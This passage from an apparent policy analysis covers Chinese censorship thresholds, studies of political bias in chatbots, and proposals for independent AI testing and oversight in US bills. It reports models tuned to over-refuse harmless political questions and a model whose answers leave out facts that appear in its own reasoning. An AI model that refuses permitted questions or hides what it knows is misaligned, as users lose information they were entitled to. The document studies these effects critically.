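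But the thresholds encourage developers to make models refuse more than they have to. A model that would refuse exactly 95% of all the forbidden questions has only about a 57% chance of passing on a sample of 300, compared with about 98% for a model that would refuse 97%. The regulator's own questions are another reason to leave a margin. Many questions, such as one about an unpopular local official, also belong in neither refusal bank, and a developer loses little in the test if its model refuses them.

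The letter T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so companies may in principle ignore it. But the standard sets out what a filing needs, so in practice they have much the same reason to follow it as American developers have to join a voluntary review that could affect the release of their models.

The Chinese state is also a customer. In early 2025 local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, and the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI civil servants" based on them. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the state planning agency issued guidance on how government offices should use large models. The Cyberspace Administration, which decides whether a model may reach the public, therefore also influences how the government uses it. A developer that displeases the regulator could lose both markets, although the filing rules alone are enough to explain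 developers' caution.

### What Chinese models refuse or leave out

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

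The difference between Chinese and American models could come from the law or from the training data, because a model trained on a censored internet may lack information about some events. Pan and Xu asked the questions in both Chinese and English to distinguish these explanations. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between the two languages. This suggests that training data is not the whole explanation, since there is plenty of English writing on these subjects. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese developers may filter their English data too.

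A second study, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), examined what a model leaves out of the answers it does give. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara gave DeepSeek's model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its answers with the reasoning it writes out first. The answers often omitted or reworded facts that appeared in the reasoning, particularly references to government accountability and public protest. Because the model had learned these facts, gaps in its training data cannot explain the omissions.

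Language does matter for some models, as CAISI found with Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers may also treat foreign users differently on purpose. *POW* (2025), a paper on the range of political views that models will express, cites a 2024 finding that Chinese models differ between their domestic and international versions. A developer that keeps two versions because the law covers only one is reasoning the same way as an American company that keeps a separate version for the government.

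Both studies find that models withhold information, but neither can separate legal duty from over-compliance. A developer could have trained a model to refuse a question because the regulator tests it, or because someone feared that the regulator might. To tell these apart, researchers would need the regulator's questions and the results of failed filings. They could then check whether models also refuse harmless questions that no official had objected to. This would be only a start, because the regulator's questions change.

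### Whether American models changed after 2025

No study has established whether the 2025 order changed American models' political answers. In the best-known test since then, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to six models for The Washington Post 11 months after Trump signed the order.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7% and presented both sides in the rest.

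These figures suggest that the order did not strongly affect every federal supplier. OpenAI and Google both had Pentagon agreements, yet their models came first and last. DeepSeek had no federal contracts, and its model scored close to OpenAI's, which suggests that the models learned much of their slant from similar text. But the test took place only once, so it cannot show whether the order changed any model's score. Without the order, GPT-5.5 might have scored 95% and Gemini 7%.

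The scoring is also debatable. The Decoder pointed out that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a model that presents both sides may be less accurate. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory. That answer might satisfy an official who wants neutrality but not one who wants good advice.

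Models' political leanings also shift without any government order. *“Turning right”?* ran a political questionnaire more than 3,000 times on different versions of ChatGPT and found that newer versions had moved significantly to the right, although they were still on the libertarian left. The model names in ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* date the versions to June and November 2023, so the shift happened well over a year before the order. A researcher who found the same shift between 2024 and 2026 might easily have attributed it to Trump.

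The wording of a question can affect the stance a model expresses as much as the version of the model does. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, 216 stances in all. Different ways of prompting changed 98 of them, and changing the language had the largest effect. A comparison over time therefore has to repeat exactly the same questions many times.

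Researchers seldom have the older answers they need. Companies update their models often and without telling users, but most studies test a single version once, as Aksoy, Weber and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that nobody can recover what a chatbot would have said last month and recommended asking the same questions every day or week.

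With such records, researchers could compare companies that sell to the government with companies that don't. Suppose one-sided answers fell from 60% to 45% at a federal supplier after the order, and from 58% to 50% at a company with no federal sales. The supplier's drop was 7 points larger, and the order might have caused that difference. The other 8 points probably reflect something that affected both companies, such as new training methods or customers wanting less opinionated chatbots. Even the 7 points would be uncertain, because a company with no federal sales may still want some and may have changed its model in response to the order.

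## Ways to separate or check the roles

Splitting an agency is the best-known remedy for conflicting roles, but its record is mixed. Milder options include separating testers from decision-makers and bringing in outside auditors. Members of Congress had proposed several of these for AI by December 2026. Every option, including a split, loses some of the benefits of combining the roles.

### The case for keeping the roles together

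Many of the people who can test a model's hacking abilities work for agencies that want to use those abilities. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a clearance, and a new testing company that waited as long would miss several generations of models.

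The United States has only about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a system of private assessors built from scratch. A private assessor that offended one developer might lose a fifth of its possible customers.

There is also a political reason to include the intelligence agencies. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, predicted on a Lawfare podcast that the first national security crisis would destroy a testing body that had left them out (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues 2026, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*). The agencies would then take over in a hurry, probably with fewer rules than if they had had a limited role from the start.

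The last advantage is leverage over developers. A tester without it sees only what developers choose to show, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. If two of five developers have poor safeguards and both decline a voluntary test, the testers will report that every model they examined had good safeguards. The Pentagon can make testing a condition of a contract, and few suppliers would turn down the contract.

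But a law can require developers to give testers access without making the tester a customer. The EU's AI Office can already demand a model for evaluation, and a legal duty also applies to developers that do not want government contracts. The argument from leverage therefore supports giving testers a right of access, but does little to justify combining testing with buying. The argument from expertise is harder to answer, because Congress can create a legal power much faster than the government can train experienced testers.

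### Walls inside an agency

American law often lets one agency both investigate and judge a company, as long as different people do the two jobs. Under section 554(d) of Title 5, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case, or another with related facts, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings. Investigators also may not supervise the official who hears the evidence. A similar rule for purchasing would have stopped Emil Michael from both negotiating with Anthropic and assessing whether the company was a security risk.

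As it stands, section 554(d) would hardly affect frontier models. It applies only where another law requires a formal hearing, and it does not cover military functions or decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests. Applications for a first licence are exempt, partly because the decision-maker may need the staff's advice on technical questions. The head of the agency is exempt too, so a commerce secretary could direct an investigation and then rule on it. Congress has also exempted export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Fable and Mythos.

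The Constitution does not fill these gaps. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical licensing board had investigated a doctor and planned to decide whether to suspend his license. The Supreme Court unanimously held that combining these roles did not by itself make the board unfair. Unlike the mayor of Monroeville, the board's members were not responsible for village finances that depended on the fines they imposed.

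An internal wall deals with the conflict that arises when one official has two jobs, but not with pressure from a shared boss. It can also keep useful information from the decision-maker. Suppose a model scores 71 on a test with a limit of 70, and the testers know that the score varies by four points from one run to the next. The person deciding on the release needs to know that. Section 554(d) suggests a way to tell them, since it still allows investigators to give evidence openly. If the testers had to put all their advice in writing, and the developer could see it and reply, the decision-maker would still learn about the variation.

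### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon has had a stronger arrangement for weapons since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Operational testing means trying a weapon in realistic conditions with the kind of soldiers who will use it. The army, navy and air force run these tests and usually want the weapon, but the director approves the test plans and reports separately on the results.

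Several rules protect the director's independence. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director can take concerns to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has told the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The manufacturer's staff generally cannot take part in the tests.

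One of the office's first cases was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The army had spent about $1.8 billion on it when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after operational tests showed that it added little to existing defences. But the director can only report, and the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that has done badly in tests. It can also buy many before the tests are over. Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the plane was approved for full production in March 2024.

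In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He said a review had found redundant work and the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office had roughly 250 programmes to oversee, so the number per person rose from fewer than three to more than five. The secretary could weaken the director's reports by cutting the staff who wrote them, even though the law protected the director's right to report.

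A similar office for AI could tell the Pentagon when a model it wanted was unreliable, and tell Congress if the Pentagon bought it anyway. This would help soldiers more than the public, because an office that tests whether a model suits a military mission has little reason to test whether the public can use it safely. Congress would also have to protect the office's budget and staff, perhaps by setting a minimum for both.

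### Outside assessors that the government pays

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres to check the classified AI benchmark. Universities and nonprofits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They could start sooner than a new company because they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

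Under this plan, someone outside the NSA could notice if the scoring software had counted failures as successes. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

But the assessors would depend on the Pentagon. The proposal presents the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, which they are for technical work. But another of the four candidates, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long done research for the NSA. The centres' agreements with their sponsors run for at most five years before the government has to renew them, and a centre that wants a renewal has reason to consider what its sponsor would like to hear. Anticipatory compliance could therefore affect the assessor as well as the developer.

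Using two centres would help with honest mistakes. If each wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, both will clear only 1% of dangerous models. But if both are lenient because the Pentagon wants the model, they will tend to clear the same dangerous models, and the second check will help much less. A sponsor that does not buy AI for military use would be a better safeguard than a second centre with the same sponsor.

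### Private verifiers and the Gujarat experiment

Several bills in Congress would instead have the government license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which supports this approach, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that rules fixed in law could not keep up with the technology. Competition might well produce better tests, but if developers choose their own verifiers, a reputation for finding serious faults may not attract customers.

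An experiment in India measured how much damage this can do. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an outside firm audit them every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of a different system, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 factories, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

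- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the factories soon after the auditors and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had missed or hidden violations at about half of the factories, and many of their false readings were just below the limit.

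Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move the median factory to a point where about 42% of factories were cleaner. The improvement was modest, but the researchers had not changed the pollution limits or the penalties.

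The new rules came as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Under random assignment, an auditor cannot win a client by being lenient, and with re-checks, leniency may cost the auditor money. Suppose a verifier of AI models expects to earn an extra $2 million from future work if it overlooks a fault, but would lose a licence worth $15 million if a re-check exposed this. If the government re-checks one assessment in five, the expected loss is $3 million and the verifier does better by reporting the fault. If it re-checks only one in ten, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the verifier does better by keeping quiet.

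An AI model is in one respect easier to re-check than a factory's emissions, because emissions change from day to day while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the verifier tested. Measurement is harder, though. Gujarat's auditors compared known pollutants with a numerical limit, whereas two competent AI testers may disagree about how to measure uplift. Gujarat's regulator was also not a major customer of the factories, so the experiment did not test the conflict that arises from buying. If the Commerce Department ran the central fund for AI verifiers, they would no longer depend on developers, but they would depend on a department that answers to the same president as the Pentagon.

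Current American plans include only some features of the Gujarat reform. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to commission an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer picks the auditor and may pay it, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. The six companies in the White House accord also hire their own external auditors. They aim to have a board committee at each company review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA.

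The FRONTIER Act requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models that the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This discourages leniency, but it also gives verifiers a reason to recommend every remedy they can think of. A developer that receives a long list of recommendations may struggle to tell which problems most concern its verifier.

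### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version of the plan and that Bessent, the treasury secretary, was involved in the review.

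Such a body would not be waiting to use the models it tested, and the White House could not cut its funding as easily as it could CAISI's. Elham Tabassi, NIST's former chief AI adviser, told Klonick and colleagues that industry involvement might also help it act faster than a government agency. But its income would come from the companies it assessed. FINRA can manage this conflict partly because it has more than 3,000 member firms and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. If five or six frontier developers paid in proportion to their revenue, one company might supply $80 million of a $200 million budget. If membership were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave over a bad result.

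The government would also still be involved. Nguyen and his co-authors had warned that the new body could become a "bespoke intelligence community subsidiary" if its designers handled national security badly. It could then depend on the developers for money and on the NSA for secret information, and so have reasons to please both. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said that America's allies would be slow to trust a body designed only by the US government and American companies.

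Tabassi also doubted that the science was ready. She said that when the Food and Drug Administration began to regulate medicines based on trial results, researchers had more or less settled how to run a trial. An AI standards body would have to develop its measurement methods while using them. A government tester would face the same difficulty, and without settled methods, any tester with a conflict of interest has more room to choose one that suits its funder.

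### Published criteria, reports to Congress and courts

Governments can also leave the roles as they are and make official decisions easier to check. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for choosing the "trusted partners" that get new models early. An official could still prefer an ally's company, but would have to explain why a hospital network with the same qualifications had to wait.

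If the government publishes its pass threshold, a developer can test privately and submit a model only when it expects to pass. If each version of an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries ten versions has a 65% chance of finding at least one that passes. Tabassi warned that developers will train models to pass any benchmark that controls release. She also noted that when a tester announces that a model has passed, the public takes this to mean the model is safe. The government can make the test harder to game by publishing its rules but keeping its questions secret. Whether the public misunderstands a pass depends on how carefully the government describes the result.

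Reports to Congress can help if testers send them directly. When White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June, no law required CAISI to report its results. A law could require CAISI to give the relevant committees every completed evaluation within, say, 30 days, with a classified version where necessary. The commerce secretary could add comments but not withhold the report. Members of Congress have their own political interests, but these differ between the two parties, so someone in Congress would probably want to ask about an embarrassing result.

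The Center for American Progress proposed in August that the president have a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose any restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Congress would find that difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A restriction that expired automatically unless Congress renewed it would avoid this problem, because the president would need votes in Congress to keep it in place.

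Courts are independent of the agencies that test and buy, but they are often slow. The D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's designation 200 days after the company filed it, while the export controls on Fable lasted 18 days. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control law from the statute that people normally use to sue federal agencies. Developers are left with narrower arguments, such as that the agency exceeded its powers. A new law could restore ordinary review and require judges to rule on an emergency order within a week or two. Courts can't review what developers do to comply before an order is issued, so judicial review is most useful when the law also forces officials to put their objections in writing.

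### The three bills in Congress

Three substantial bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
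|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised since its introduction in July | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who assesses models or developers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind developers | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |

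The FRONTIER Act's July text has the most detailed rules on independence, and they concern independence from the AI industry. A verifier must disclose where its money comes from and show that developers do not control it. The licensing rules do not address whether it also works for the Pentagon or another agency that wants the model, so a company with a large defence contract could qualify as independent.

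Two definitions in the July text would also matter to a government that buys AI. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier would not have to count the danger if the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an autonomous weapon. The other definition treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would then have to weigh benefits, possibly including those to the government, when their most useful contribution is an accurate estimate of the danger.

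The regulator would have little protection from the rest of the Commerce Department. Under the July text, the commerce secretary, who also promotes American exports, would appoint the under secretary who runs the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The July text also gave the new office no budget of its own and did not mention CAISI. The secretary would also hold the strongest power over developers. He or she could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

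The MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observed that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers could challenge a formal refusal, but the Commerce Department would gain leverage because every new advanced model would need a licence. Before announcing the bill, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. He was discussing companies that regulate themselves, and did not say how to keep the monitors independent of the government.

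The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in replacing private verifiers with officials. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. The developer would neither choose nor pay the tester, which avoids the problem seen in Gujarat. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to see things as its staff do. Partly for this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves the inspectors it stations at reactors to another site within seven years. Embedded evaluators would also learn about unreleased models, costs and weaknesses, which would be useful to a government negotiator.

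The draft would turn CAISI, which now has no formal power, into a very powerful agency by letting it limit how fast a company's models improve. The sponsors promised due process and described the emergency power as a targeted one for serious and immediate dangers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The timing is a weakness because the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. The secretary could therefore stop a model before the government had set the standards for judging it.

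Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills describes a rule separating the new regulator from government purchasing. Congress could add one in a few lines, barring anyone who negotiates federal AI contracts from taking part in release decisions and forbidding evaluators to share a developer's confidential information with buyers. Separating the regulator from the department's other missions would be harder, because the secretary is responsible for all of them. A director with a fixed term, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct, would have more freedom, but the Supreme Court is increasingly hostile to such limits on the president's power.

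Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, one of two narrower alternatives to a Commerce regulator, would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA test the models. He introduced it in November with the Republican Mike Lawler. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment. This would make good use of the agency's expertise, but it would also give a likely user of the models a large say in whether anyone else gets them. The bill limits the NSA's ability to gain by delay. A review may take 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer may go ahead if the government misses the deadline. But this also means an understaffed tester could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

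The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Unlike Commerce, Homeland Security does not have to promote American technology abroad, so it would avoid that conflict of interest. But it uses AI itself, and it helped design the June review process.

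None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has dismissed calls for strong regulation, but he might accept a bill that mostly wrote his administration's existing powers into law.

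### Codifying or moving CAISI

The executive branch created CAISI by its own decision, and a president could abolish it the same way. Several proposals would write it into law. MeriTalk reported that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026. A June amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a similar centre inside NIST within 60 days. The amendment appears to belong to the AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

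A legal basis would make CAISI harder to close and might help it recruit, since few specialists want to join an office that could be shut down. It would not prevent the White House from removing a director or stopping a report unless the law also covered appointments and publication. For example, the Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have given CAISI $100 million a year and the job of licensing verifiers, but the commerce secretary would have appointed its director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

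That draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Leaving NIST could bring the director closer to the secretary, which might increase CAISI's influence over decisions like the one on Fable. The move would also remove a layer of scientific managers between the testers and a politician. The AI Security and Innovation Act asks only for a study of such a move.

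Some legislators have considered moving CAISI to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, Transformer reported. They have discussed three:

- The Department of Energy has supercomputers and nuclear expertise. It also builds nuclear weapons and has a computing agreement with AI companies, so it has some of the interests that made the Atomic Energy Commission a poor regulator.
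- The Pentagon has plenty of money and secure facilities, but it is the customer whose dispute with Anthropic made these conflicts so visible.
- The State Department buys less AI than the Pentagon and knows how to negotiate with foreign governments. Diplomats might want a favourable result for an ally's model, however, and the department has little experience of testing software.

A standalone agency would not have these missions, but it would have to build its own secure facilities and recruit from the same small group of experts. It would still need the NSA's help with classified threats. It would also have only one job to defend when Congress set its budget, which might leave it with less political support than an agency that also sold or gave something away.
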